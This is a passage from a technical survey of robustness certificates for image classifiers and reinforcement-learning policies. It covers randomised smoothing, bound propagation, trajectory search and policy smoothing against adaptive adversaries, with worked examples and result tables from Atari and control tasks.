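Another method works for some non-convex sets. It uses a certificate based on Rényi divergence, which remains valid for the retained votes if the retained noise never varies too widely in any direction. Khilji and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes. They kept the noisy copies that fell in two parallel bands.

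| Method | Images certified at 0.2 | Images certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No test, ordinary smoothing | 948 | 529 |
| Test, with the Rényi certificate | 892 | 381 |
| Test, with shares of all copies | 725 | 0 |

Ordinary smoothing certified the most images at both radii, so the test did not overcome the limits. The work is mainly useful for detecting false certificates. Khilji and colleagues examined the published image code of AuditVotes, a defence that keeps only noisy copies on which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.9. The usual formula, applied to the retained votes, appeared to certify 60% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5. A valid calculation certified 32%, and smoothing without the test certified 39%. In a sample of 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases in which the prediction changed inside the radius given by the usual formula.

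They also extended their certificate to multi-step processes. For three controllers in a simulated navigation task, they certified a more than 50% chance of avoiding any safety cost if the centres of the added noise shifted by no more than 0.02 in total. This guarantee does not cover attacks on the controllers' observations.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues show that a certified prediction can be wrong, using the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, with 75% of the votes. At σ = 0.5, every input would have a certified radius of 0.34, including those that belong to other classes.

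A large radius can force an error. If an image's certified radius includes another image with a different correct label, the classifier gives both the same label, so at least one label must be wrong. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the classes lie in the data. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 might include every other image in one dataset and none in another.

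An image that someone has already attacked can also receive a certificate. Suppose a photograph lies 1.0 from a flat class boundary, and an attacker moves it 1.5 straight across, so that it lies 0.5 beyond the boundary. The certification algorithm will return the wrong class with a radius close to 0.5, and nothing in this result reveals the attack. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a boundary, but Cullen and colleagues stress that no theorem supports using a small radius to detect attacks.

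An attacker can also leave the certified region with an inconspicuous change, such as brightening a whole photograph by one level or rotating it slightly.

Cullen and colleagues also argue, citing their own earlier work, that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the radius knows that no smaller disturbance will succeed, and so can start the search with larger ones. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing radii only to people with trusted access to the model. Secrecy offers little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights, though, because that attacker can run the certification algorithm too. It helps more when outsiders can see only the model's predictions.

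More broadly, they worry that people will treat a certificate as proof of security and neglect other precautions. They warn that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

### When the attacker's limit is known

The objection about attacked inputs is much weaker if the defender knows how far the attacker can move an input. Suppose the smoothed classifier labels a clean image correctly, with a certified radius of 0.5 at that image. An attacker who can move the image by less than 0.5 cannot change the label, so the prediction on the attacked image is also correct. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant in this case.

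Certified accuracy applies this reasoning to a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet test photographs at radius 0.5, so no attack below that size can reduce the exact smoothed classifier's accuracy on the test set below about 49%, apart from the small chance of error in the certificates. Using this figure to estimate accuracy on new photographs also assumes that they resemble the test set.

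In use, the defender sees only the received image, which an attacker may already have altered. A certificate for that image can still show that any attack did not change the label. If the attacker can move an image by at most 0.3 and the received image has a certified radius of 0.5, the clean original must lie within the certified region, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The label may still be wrong, but only if the classifier would also have mislabelled the clean image.

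The same check applies to the attack across the flat boundary. A defender who knew the attacker could move the photograph by 1.5 would not rely on a certified radius of 0.5.

Using a certificate this way requires a limit on the attacker that the mathematics does not supply, such as the known error range of a sensor. Stickers and rotations may change an input by more than any useful norm limit. For a policy, the limit must also hold throughout an episode, during which small disturbances at each step add up.

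## Certificates on single actions

Methods for classifiers apply directly to a policy that chooses from a short list of actions, with actions in place of classes. Many such policies use a Q-network, which takes an observation and gives each action a Q-value. The Q-value estimates the total future reward if the policy takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a per-step certificate has to prove that no permitted disturbance can give a different action the highest Q-value.

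### Training for unchanged actions

Bound propagation can prove that a policy's chosen action stays the same for all permitted observations. For each alternative action, a verifier computes an upper bound on that action's Q-value minus the chosen action's Q-value over those observations. If every bound is negative, the action cannot change.

As with image classifiers, certification fails for networks that were not trained for it. Zhang and colleagues tested Q-networks on Atari video games against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. They could not certify any actions of the networks trained in the ordinary way, and attacks reduced the score in Pong from the maximum of 21 to the minimum of −21. Training on attacked frames did not help.

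They obtained much better results by adding a penalty to the training loss. If a* is the action chosen at the undisturbed observation, the penalty is

max( largest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*), −c ),

where ŝ can be any permitted observation, a can be any other action, and c is a small positive number. The penalty falls as the worst-case lead of a* grows, until that lead reaches c. Since nobody can compute the largest value exactly, the training uses an upper bound from linear relaxation. The table shows the results for policies trained this way.

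| Game | Clean score | Score under attack | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

In Freeway, the penalty lowered the clean score from 34 to 30. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the penalty with attacks instead of bounds, the Pong policy still scored 21 under attack, but they could certify none of its actions.

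RADIAL-RL, introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), also trains policies with verification bounds. One version minimises an upper bound on the ordinary training loss under attack. Another computes a range for each action's Q-value and penalises overlap between the ranges, because an action whose range lies entirely above the others keeps the highest Q-value under any attack the bounds cover. The second version works better for Q-networks, according to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022).

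As with classifiers, the certificates come from checking the trained network, but for a policy this is done at each observation. Both kinds of training prepare a policy only for disturbances within the threat model. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that ordinary policies were more robust to changes in brightness, contrast and rotation than policies trained with either method.

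An action that an attack cannot change may also be a bad one. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the best policy earns a discounted return of 100 without an attacker, but 0 if the attacker can make any state look like any other. A policy that picks one of two actions at random is perfectly robust because it ignores its observations, but it earns only 50 with or without the attacker.

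### Choosing the best worst case

A classifier can abstain when certification fails, but a policy has to act at every step. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) therefore uses the bounds to choose the action. Its method, CARRL, computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over all the true states that could have produced the observation, and takes the action with the highest bound.

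Suppose a robot observes a pedestrian, but an attacker may have shifted the pedestrian's apparent position.

| Action | Q-value at the observed position | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Turn | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

An ordinary policy goes straight, while CARRL turns. CARRL also certifies that turning is at most 0.4 worse than the best action, because no action can be worth more than 0.9 in the true state and turning is worth at least 0.5. It does not guarantee that the action is the same as it would have been without the attack.

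The certificate relies on accurate Q-values. If the network's values could be wrong by up to 0.1, the maximum loss from the action would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. With exact values, one could add up these maximum losses over an episode to bound the total loss of expected return. But Everett and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring a deep network converges to the correct values is an open problem.

In tests on the cart-pole task, with episodes of up to 200 steps, an attacker who could change each observed number by 0.075, which is about 4.3 degrees for the pole's angle, reduced the average return from 200 to 105. CARRL restored it to 200 when it allowed for errors of up to 0.1. An earlier version of the method, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), raised the return under random noise from 141 to 180. Choosing an action took 0.68 milliseconds, compared with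 0.24 for the original network.

Allowing for larger errors can make the policy too cautious. In a simulation of a robot avoiding a pedestrian, larger allowances reduced collisions, but above about 0.2 metres the average reward fell sharply. At 2 metres the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. The bounds become looser as the allowance grows, and cautious actions can take the robot into situations it never met in training.

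For Pong, Everett and colleagues used a narrower threat model, in which the attacker moves the ball down by a few pixels. CARRL could then find the exact worst case without bound propagation, by running the network once for each possible ball position.

### Smoothing the Q-values

Randomised smoothing can also certify single actions. One could add noise to the observation, count how often the policy chooses each action and apply the smoothing theorem unchanged. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead defines a smoothed value Q̃(s, a) as the average of Q(s + ε, a) over Gaussian noise ε, and its smoothed policy takes the action with the highest smoothed value.

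Section by section, the proof is the same as for the Lipschitz version of the smoothing theorem, which applies to any score between 0 and 1. If all Q-values lie between Vmin and Vmax, each average can be rescaled to

q = (Q̃ − Vmin) / (Vmax − Vmin).

With q₁ for the best action and q₂ for the runner-up, the action cannot change under any disturbance with an ℓ2 norm below

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

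For example, if σ = 0.1, the Q-values lie between 0 and 10, and the two best averages are 8 and 6, the certified radius is 0.029. If the only known bounds on the Q-values are −10 and 20, the same averages give a radius of 0.008.

A Q-network's outputs have no natural range, unlike a classifier's vote shares. Wu and colleagues estimate one by running the policy and recording the Q-values it produces. Another observation might produce a value outside this range and invalidate the proof, so they clip every output to the range before averaging. The certificate then holds for the clipped policy even if the estimate is poor. However, too wide a range shrinks the certified radius, and too narrow a range can erase the difference between two actions' values.

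Averaging can give a much smaller radius than voting. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 6.1 and 6.0 on every noisy copy, and Q-values can range from 0 to 10. Ten thousand unanimous votes would certify a radius of more than 3σ, but the averages give only 0.013σ. However, averaging accounts for how much the Q-values differ. An action that is slightly better on most noisy copies but disastrous on the rest can win the vote and still have the lower average.

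Wu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error in an average of values from a known range. The Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply because the averages are not vote shares. With 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.05, the margin is 1.2% of the range for each action, so the averages for the two best actions must differ by at least 2.4% of the range for the leading action to be certified. Otherwise, the policy still takes the leading action, but without a certificate.

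*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also derives a per-step radius from bounds on the expected Q-values.

### Results in Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues compared policies trained with six methods on Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and on Pong. They certified 500 steps in each of ten episodes, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

In Freeway, RADIAL-RL had the largest certified radii at every noise level up to σ = 1.0, where its radius reached about 1.6. The policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty kept improving with heavier noise and exceeded a radius of 2.0 at σ = 4.0, with no loss of clean performance. Policies from ordinary training, training on noisy frames and adversarial training had small radii at every noise level.

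In Pong, the penalty computed from bounds gave the largest radii, but nearly all the policies needed a noise level between 0.01 and 0.03. At σ = 0.03, sampling error alone keeps the radius below 0.07, even if the two best actions lie at opposite ends of the range. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between Pong and Freeway to the games themselves, since Freeway is more stable.

The small radii in Pong are compatible with the 100% certification by bound propagation, because the radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm and bound propagation used the ℓ∞ norm. In any image with more than about 320 values, changing every value by 1/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm above 0.07, which the smoothing certificate does not cover.

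The certified radius in Pong also rises and falls with each point:

1. While the ball flies towards the opponent, the radius is small, because the policy's moves matter little.
2. After the opponent returns the ball, the radius grows as the paddle moves into position.
3. As the ball approaches the policy's own paddle, the radius rises quickly, because one action is clearly better than the others.
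4. When the opponent misses and the ball disappears, the radius drops sharply.

The certified radius is largest at the steps that an attacker with a limited budget per episode would choose to attack. At the steps with the smallest radii, changing the action often reduces the return only slightly. A per-step certificate cannot reflect this, because it covers only whether the action changes.

### Why single-action guarantees do not add up

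If the per-step budget is smaller than the certified radius at every step, no action changes, and in a deterministic environment the return stays the same. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee Pong scores in this way for the starting conditions they tested.

An episode's certified radius is the smallest radius of any of its steps. If 499 steps have a radius of 1.0 and one has a radius of 0.01, the guarantee for the episode extends only to 0.01. In Pong, the step with the smallest radius may well come when the ball is not even on the screen. A high certification rate can still leave some actions in an episode uncertified. At BankHeist's rate of 98.4%, an episode of 1,000 steps would contain about 16 uncertified actions.

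If even one action can change, each alternative leads to a different state, and each of those states needs its own certificate. With three possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) trajectories.

Smoothing adds another problem, because each certificate has its own chance of error. With a failure probability of 0.001 per step, the chance of at least one false certificate in 500 steps can be as high as 0.5. If the errors are independent, it is about 0.39.

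This problem is the easiest to fix. Reducing the failure probability to 0.000002 per step brings the total over 500 steps back to 0.001. Under Hoeffding's inequality, that takes only 1.9 times as many noisy copies for the same margin. Computing 3.5 billion certificates would be impractical, but even then each would need only about four times as many copies.

Adaptive adversaries are less of a problem for per-step certificates, because a correct certificate covers every disturbance within the radius, however the attacker chose it, provided that the policy draws fresh noise afterwards. As with a smoothed classifier, sampling error can still change the action when a disturbance is only just inside the radius.

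### Searching the possible trajectories

Wu and colleagues turn per-step radii into a return certificate by searching the trajectories that an attacker could cause. They first calculate a series of radii for each state. Below the first radius, only the best action is possible; below the second, only the best two are, and so on. The later radii use the same formula as before, with the third-best or a lower-ranked action in place of the runner-up.

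The search starts with no disturbance and gradually raises the per-step budget. Suppose an episode has three steps, two possible actions at each step and an undisturbed return of 3, and the certified radii at the three steps are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. With a budget below 0.1, no action can change, so the return is certain to be 3.

At a budget of 0.1, the attacker may be able to change the second action, which leads to a new state. If the radius in that state is only 0.05, both actions are possible there, and the search follows each to the end. If these branches produce returns of 2 and 1, the lower bound falls to 1. The next budget to examine is 0.3, when the first action could change as well.

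If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its total reaches the lowest return found so far. It also stores results for states it has already explored. Even so, the number of trajectories can grow exponentially with episode length, and some searches took four to five days.

The environment must be deterministic, because the search tries each action once and treats the result as the only possible one. Wu and colleagues made the Atari games deterministic by fixing their random seeds. The search must also return to earlier states to try other actions, which is possible in a simulator but rarely with a physical robot. The bound applies only to the chosen starting state.

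For the Atari games, Wu and colleagues searched episodes of 200 steps. In Freeway, RADIAL-RL again did best, with a guaranteed score of 2 at a per-step budget of 1.2 and σ = 0.75. At a budget of 1.5, it guaranteed a score of 1 with σ = 1.5, but nothing with σ = 4.0. In Pong, the search found useful bounds only for small budgets and low noise. For the cart and pole, the search covered 10 steps, which allow at most 1,024 sequences of actions.

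The bounds were often tight. Over a wide range of budgets, attacks reduced the return exactly to the certified minimum, and never below it.

Confidence in these bounds is much lower. Wu and colleagues use α = 0.05 for each state and give the overall confidence as 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of states in which an attack is possible. This is only 36% when N = 20. Their threat model allows a disturbance at every step, although they argue that N is usually small because real attackers can disturb only a few. A smaller α would solve this problem with little downside.

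### Continuous actions

Everett and colleagues left continuous actions as an open question. If a cart's motor can apply any force between −1 and 1, almost any change in the observation will change the force slightly. A certificate that the action stays exactly the same would then have a radius of zero. A more useful certificate bounds how much the action can change.

Zhang and colleagues compute such limits with bound propagation. During training, they penalise the largest change in the action that a permitted disturbance could cause. The table shows results for four simulated robots. The limits are ℓ2 norms averaged over 50 episodes, with each part of the action scaled from −1 to 1. The returns are for policies trained with the penalty.

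| Task | Limit on action change, ordinary training | Limit, with penalty | Clean return | Return under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.61 | 0.05 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.49 | 0.20 | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| Walker2d | 2.48 | 0.17 | 4,540 | 1,986 |

A tight limit on the action does not imply a stable return. The hopping robot has the tightest limit in the table, but attacks reduced its return by 62%. The pendulum has the loosest limit, and no attack lowered its return. Small errors may make a hopping robot fall, whereas a balancing task can leave time to correct larger ones.

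Other policies draw their actions at random from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the observation. For these, a certificate can limit the total variation distance D, the most by which a disturbance can change the probability of any set of actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss of expected discounted return is at most

2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × Rmax × D,

where Rmax is the largest possible size of a single reward and D is the largest distance in any state. At γ = 0.99, this is about 19,800 × Rmax × D. If rewards are never negative, the whole return is at most 100 × Rmax, so the theorem is informative only when D is below about 0.005.

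Their certificates are far from that. They limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions, which limits D. For the hopping robot, the average divergence bound of 0.123 allows D to reach 0.20. For a simulated humanoid, the penalty reduced the bound from more than 900,000 to 3.5, but that still allows D to reach 0.82, out of a maximum of 1.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies the removal of weights from policy networks, gives a formula for the change in a Gaussian policy's mean action. Under a disturbance of size ε, the mean moves by at most

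J × ε + ½ × β × ε².

Here J measures how strongly the mean responds to small changes at the current observation, and β bounds how quickly that response can vary nearby. ReLU networks generally have no finite β because their response changes abruptly at each bend, so the formula needs a smoother network.

If the action noise has the same standard deviation τ in every direction, D is at most the movement of the mean divided by τ√(2π). For example, with J = 0.5, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the mean moves by at most 0.055. If τ = 0.2, the attacker can change the probability of any set of actions by at most 11 percentage points. More action noise would reduce this figure but make the robot's movements less precise. Bringing D below 0.005 without adding noise would require limiting the mean's movement to 0.0025.

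## Certificates on the return of a whole episode

A return certificate bounds only the return of the whole episode, so it can hold even when individual actions change. Under per-step certification, any changed action counts as a failure, even if it hardly affects the return.

Smoothing can provide a bound on how far an attack could lower an episode's return, if it covers the whole episode. At every step, the policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to its observation and acts on the noisy version. To certify the policy, one runs many such episodes without an attacker, records the returns, and calculates the bound from them.

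A policy of this kind takes less compute to run than a smoothed classifier because the network runs once per step, on one noisy copy of the observation instead of 100 or more. The test episodes also measure the exact policy that will be deployed, whereas a smoothed classifier only estimates its most frequent answer and sometimes abstains. However, the policy has to perform well on noisy observations.

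### Smoothing the return

Wu and colleagues proposed one such method, which they call global smoothing, alongside their search over trajectories. They join the disturbances from all H steps into one list and define a function F that gives the return for any such list. Averaging F over Gaussian noise gives a smoothed return F̃, which cannot change quickly as the disturbances change.

If the attacker can add a disturbance of size ε at every step, the ℓ2 norm of the whole list is at most ε√H. Wu and colleagues derive two bounds from this. The expectation bound guarantees that the average return under attack is at least

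F̃(0) − L × ε√H, where L = √(2/π) × (Jmax − Jmin)/σ.

Jmin and Jmax are the lowest and highest possible returns. With σ = 0.2 and a disturbance of 0.02 at each of 100 steps, the bound allows the attack to lower the return by 80% of the range between them. At 400 steps it allows 160%, so it guarantees nothing. Measuring returns from the middle of the range would halve L, but the bound would still be weak. Wu and colleagues consider it too loose for practical use. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), whose *ReCePS* is a later method for certifying returns, also found it much weaker than the alternatives.

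The percentile bound is tighter. It guarantees that the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

For the median, p is 0.5. With the same noise and disturbances over 100 steps, p′ is 0.16, so the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the undisturbed returns. Over 400 steps, the guaranteed minimum falls to the 2nd percentile.

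The number of test episodes limits how low a quantile this method can use. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, even the lowest recorded return is a valid bound only if p′ is at least 0.0003. For the median, ε√H must therefore be below 3.4σ, which limits ε to about 0.15σ in an episode of 500 steps.

In Freeway, the percentile bound was highest for policies trained with RADIAL-RL. For these policies and those trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, raising σ to 1.0 hardly lowered the bound, even when the attack grew too. In Pong, the policies trained with the penalty did best.

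### Why an adaptive adversary breaks the proof

The function F takes a list of disturbances as input, so the list must be complete before anyone draws the noise. The proof then compares noise centred on zero with the same noise centred on that list. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that global smoothing therefore does not cover an adaptive adversary.

This excludes even simple attacks, such as computing each disturbance from the current video frame. That attack is adaptive because the frame depends on earlier actions, which depended on earlier noise.

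Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem in their paper on policy smoothing with a two-step episode in which the true observations are always the same. The policy's first action can reveal something about the first noise value, which the attacker can use to choose the second disturbance.

In a simple numerical example of the problem, each observation is a single number, σ is 1, and the attacker leaves the first observation unchanged. The attacker then raises the second observation by 1 if the first noise value was positive, and lowers it by 1 otherwise.

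Suppose each episode is plotted as a point, with the total change to the first observation on the horizontal axis and the total change to the second on the vertical axis. Without an attack, the points form a round Gaussian cloud centred on zero. A disturbance fixed in advance would move this cloud without changing its shape. The adaptive attack moves the right half up and the left half down, so the cloud is no longer a round Gaussian and the classifier proof does not apply.

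The worst-case region for the defender also differs from the classifier's, which is a half-space with a single flat boundary. Here the region consists of the lower part of the right half and the upper part of the left half. If it contains 90% of the undisturbed cloud, it contains 61% of the attacked one.

A fixed disturbance of size 1 could also reduce 90% to 61%, so in this example adapting does not help the attacker in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues proved that this holds in general for Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 budget.

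### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

Their theorem concerns any outcome that either happens or does not, such as winning a point or reaching a return of 200. Suppose the noisy policy achieves this outcome with probability at least p when there is no attacker. If an attacker has an episode budget of B, measured in the ℓ2 norm, the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The attacker may divide the budget between steps in any way. At each step, the attacker may use the current state and observation and all earlier states, observations, actions and noise, but not the noise that the policy is about to add. The theorem makes no assumptions about the policy or the environment, so it also covers environments whose next state depends on the entire history.

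For any attacker who chooses disturbances at random, some deterministic attacker does at least as well. Given any history, at least one of the random attacker's possible choices makes the outcome no more likely than the random mixture does, because the lowest value in a set cannot exceed the average. The deterministic attacker always makes the most damaging of these choices.

**Moving the budget to the first step.** A complete record of an episode includes the states, observations and actions, together with the total change ηₜ to each observation, which is the sum of the noise and the disturbance δₜ. The proof compares how likely each record is with and without the attack. Given the same total changes, the policy and the environment behave identically in both cases, so their contributions cancel. The ratio of the two probability densities is

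exp( Σₜ (2ηₜ·δₜ − ‖δₜ‖²) / (2σ²) ).

The proof then works backwards from the end of the episode. An attacker with budget left over can enlarge the last disturbance to use it up, which only makes the worst case worse. The argument next takes the attacker's last two active steps, with everything before them fixed. The proof has already turned the later disturbance to point along the first coordinate, so only its size matters, and the earlier disturbances determine that size.

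For a fixed history, the noise at these two steps therefore has a Gaussian distribution that the attacker shifts by a fixed amount. The worst case is a half-space, and its probability under the shifted distribution depends on the length of the shift but not its direction. So the attacker can put the whole remaining budget into the first coordinate of the earlier step without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this moves the entire budget into the first coordinate of the first observation.

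Only one number now differs between the attacked and undisturbed episodes. In the worst case, the outcome happens whenever the total change to that number is below σΦ⁻¹(p). The attacker shifts the number by B, which lowers the outcome's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the same formula as for a classifier, with the episode budget in place of the size of a single disturbance. The proof shows that, over all possible games and policies with the same p, no attack can push the probability lower than an attack that uses the whole budget on the first frame does in its worst case. That attack is not necessarily the best one in a particular game such as Pong. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* assumes that the attacker disturbs only the initial state, whereas Kumar and colleagues derive this as the worst case.

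The theorem also repairs Wu and colleagues' percentile bound by extending it to adaptive adversaries. Disturbances of at most ε at each of H steps fit within an episode budget of ε√H, so applying the theorem to the probability of a return at or below a given value gives the same formula for p′.

### The penalty for long episodes

The guarantee gets weaker as episodes get longer because of the square root of H. Suppose a policy succeeds in 99% of undisturbed episodes with σ = 0.2, and an attacker adds a disturbance of size 0.02 at every step.

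| Steps | Total disturbance | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 91% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 63% |
| 900 | 0.6 | 25% |

The table assumes that the policy still succeeds 99% of the time in longer episodes. A 91% guarantee over 900 steps would require either tripling the noise to 0.6 without lowering the 99% success rate, or reducing the attacker's limit to 0.0067 per step.

Per-step certificates have no such penalty. If every action is certified against a disturbance of 0.02, a longer episode matters only because it raises the chance that at least one certificate is false. A return certificate is more useful when a few actions are easy to change but have little effect, or when the attacker has a limited total budget and can concentrate it on important moments.

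For images, the episode budget is also small compared with common attacks. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by 1/255 of its range gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.33 for one frame and 3.3 over 100 frames. Guaranteeing a 91% success rate against this attack would require noise with σ = 3.3, more than three times the range from black to white. Bound propagation, however, can certify every action of a Pong policy against the same per-pixel limit.

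### From probabilities to the average return

The theorem bounds the probability of one outcome, but many tasks have more than two possible returns. For these tasks, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to the probability that the return exceeds x, for every threshold x. If returns are never negative, the average return equals the area under the curve of these probabilities plotted against x. Replacing each probability with its lower bound therefore gives a lower bound on the average.

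For example, suppose a policy earns a return of 0, 100 or 200. It reaches at least 100 in 99% of undisturbed episodes and 200 in 90%, so its average return is 100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.90 = 189. When B = σ, the theorem guarantees probabilities of at least 0.91 and 0.61, and therefore an average return of at least 152.

Nobody knows the exact curve, so it has to come from test episodes. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of error that holds at all thresholds simultaneously. For m episodes and failure probability α, the margin is

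√( ln(2/α) / (2m) ).

With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 1.4 percentage points. Even if the policy succeeded in every test episode, the certificate would have to be calculated from a success rate of 98.6%. The guaranteed success rate would then fall to one half at B = 2.2σ.

The cart-pole task allows a better estimate because the reward at each step is 1 if the pole is still up. The average return is therefore the sum of the probabilities that the pole is still up at each step. Kumar and colleagues estimated each of these 200 probabilities with a Clopper–Pearson bound, dividing the 5% failure probability among them. If every test episode succeeds, the lower bound for each step is 99.9%, and the guaranteed probability falls to one half at a perturbation size of about 3.1σ. In practice, the certificates were slightly better than those from the other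 method.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) still uses an ℓ2 episode budget and bounds the average return by adding up probabilities in this way.

### Experiments on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on the cart and pole, Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car, in which a car must reach a goal within a time limit. They trained each policy with noise and estimated its returns from 10,000 noisy episodes, with 95% confidence. The times in the table are calculated from the time they report for one episode on a single GPU.

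| Task | New observation at each step | Length of an episode | Return | Time for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 4 numbers | Up to 200 steps | Steps survived | 22 to 33 minutes |
| Pong, one round | 84 × 84 pixels | About 100 steps | 1 for winning the point, otherwise 0 | About 1.2 hours |
| Freeway | 84 × 84 pixels | 250 steps | Game score | 3.8 hours |
| Mountain Car | 2 numbers | Up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | 1.9 to 2.5 hours |

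In Mountain Car, the policy chooses its acceleration from a continuous range. This does not affect a return certificate, which depends only on whether the car reaches the goal.

The Atari games include some randomness in how the policy's actions take effect. Kumar and colleagues point out that a policy could otherwise memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations. Such a policy would be immune to attacks on observations without solving the problem the certificates address.

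For comparison, they attacked ordinary policies without noise. For policies that choose from a list of actions, their attack reserves its disturbance budget for important steps. At each step, it considers only actions whose Q-value is well below that of the best action, and searches for a disturbance that would make the policy choose one of them. It stops enlarging the disturbance as soon as the action changes. If no such disturbance fits within the budget, it leaves the observation unchanged.

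In the cart-pole task and one-round Pong, the ordinary policies earned a lower average return under one particular attack than the smoothed policies were guaranteed to earn under any attack in the threat model.

The cart-and-pole policies in the main experiment used the five most recent observations. Kumar and colleagues also tested policies that used only the latest one, which is enough to solve the task. The ordinary five-observation policy was much easier to attack than the ordinary one-observation policy, probably because it had 20 inputs instead of four. In both versions, the returns certified for the smoothed policies were still higher than the ordinary policies' returns under attack, at least for large disturbances.

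The smoothed policies did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. This could be because the certificates are loose or because the attack was weak. Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed policies by averaging Q-values over 128 noise samples and searching for a disturbance that would change which action had the highest average. However, the policy acts on a single noisy observation, so the noise at that step can undo a disturbance that works on average.

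### The failure on a full game of Pong

The certificates were not useful for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side scores 21 points. The guaranteed return was no longer clearly higher than the return an undefended policy earned under attack.

Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the worst case in the theorem, in which one disturbance can affect all future rewards. In Pong, a mistake in one round has little effect on the next, because the ball's position does not carry over, although its momentum and the paddles' positions do. To attack every round equally hard, the attacker needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the amount of noise the policy can tolerate stays the same.

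Suppose a match consisted of 21 independent rounds, the policy won 99% of them without an attack, and the attacker had a budget of σ in each round. Applying the theorem to each round separately would guarantee a 91% chance of winning that round, or about 19 of the 21 rounds on average. If the theorem were applied to the whole match instead, the attacker's budget would be √21 × σ, or about 4.6σ, and an outcome that happens in 99% of matches without an attack would have a guaranteed probability of only 1%.

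Rounds can be certified separately only if they are known to be independent, or at least if a guarantee holds from every position in which a round can start. The general theorem assumes neither, so it applies to any environment but gives a weak guarantee here.

### How close real tasks come to the worst case

Kumar and colleagues prove that their bound is tight by constructing a one-step game that reaches it. The policy takes a good action if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold, and a bad one otherwise. They set the threshold so that the policy succeeds with probability p. An attacker who adds B to that number reduces the success rate to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

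Therefore, no method that uses only p, B and σ can guarantee more. But this game is a two-class classifier with a flat boundary, and it has no later steps in which the policy could correct a mistake.

Limiting the attacker to a fixed budget per step does not improve the bound, because in some long games such an attacker can still do as much damage as the bound allows. Suppose the true observation is always zero, the policy's action equals the noisy observation, and the environment adds up the actions. The policy succeeds if the total after H steps is below a threshold. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√H, while an attacker who adds ε at every step shifts the total by εH. The shift is therefore ε√H/σ standard deviations, exactly as in the bound.

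In this game, small errors in the same direction accumulate and nothing corrects them, as when a vehicle estimates its position only by adding up its own movements. The penalty for episode length is therefore unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment.

Tasks that allow corrections, such as balancing the pole, are further from the worst case, because an attacker who used the whole budget on the first observation, as in the proof, might have little effect on the final return. A robot walking along a ledge is closer to the worst case, because one wrong action may decide the episode.

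The gap for a particular task is hard to measure. The lowest return that any attack achieves is an upper limit on the true worst case, and the certificate is a lower limit. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, these limits were far apart, and the true worst case could have been anywhere between them.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The experiments assume that an attacker can disturb each frame only once, when it first arrives. The policy stores recent frames and reuses them at later steps with the same disturbance and noise. Kumar and colleagues consider this restriction realistic for an attacker who can interfere with a sensor but not with the policy's memory. Mu and colleagues make the same assumption.

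If the attacker could also change stored frames, the certificate would not apply. One could instead treat all five frames as a new observation at every step and add fresh noise to all of them, but each disturbance could then count up to five times. In the earlier example with 100 steps, the total disturbance would grow by a factor of √5 and the guaranteed success rate would fall from 91% to 54%, even if the policy coped equally well with the new noise.

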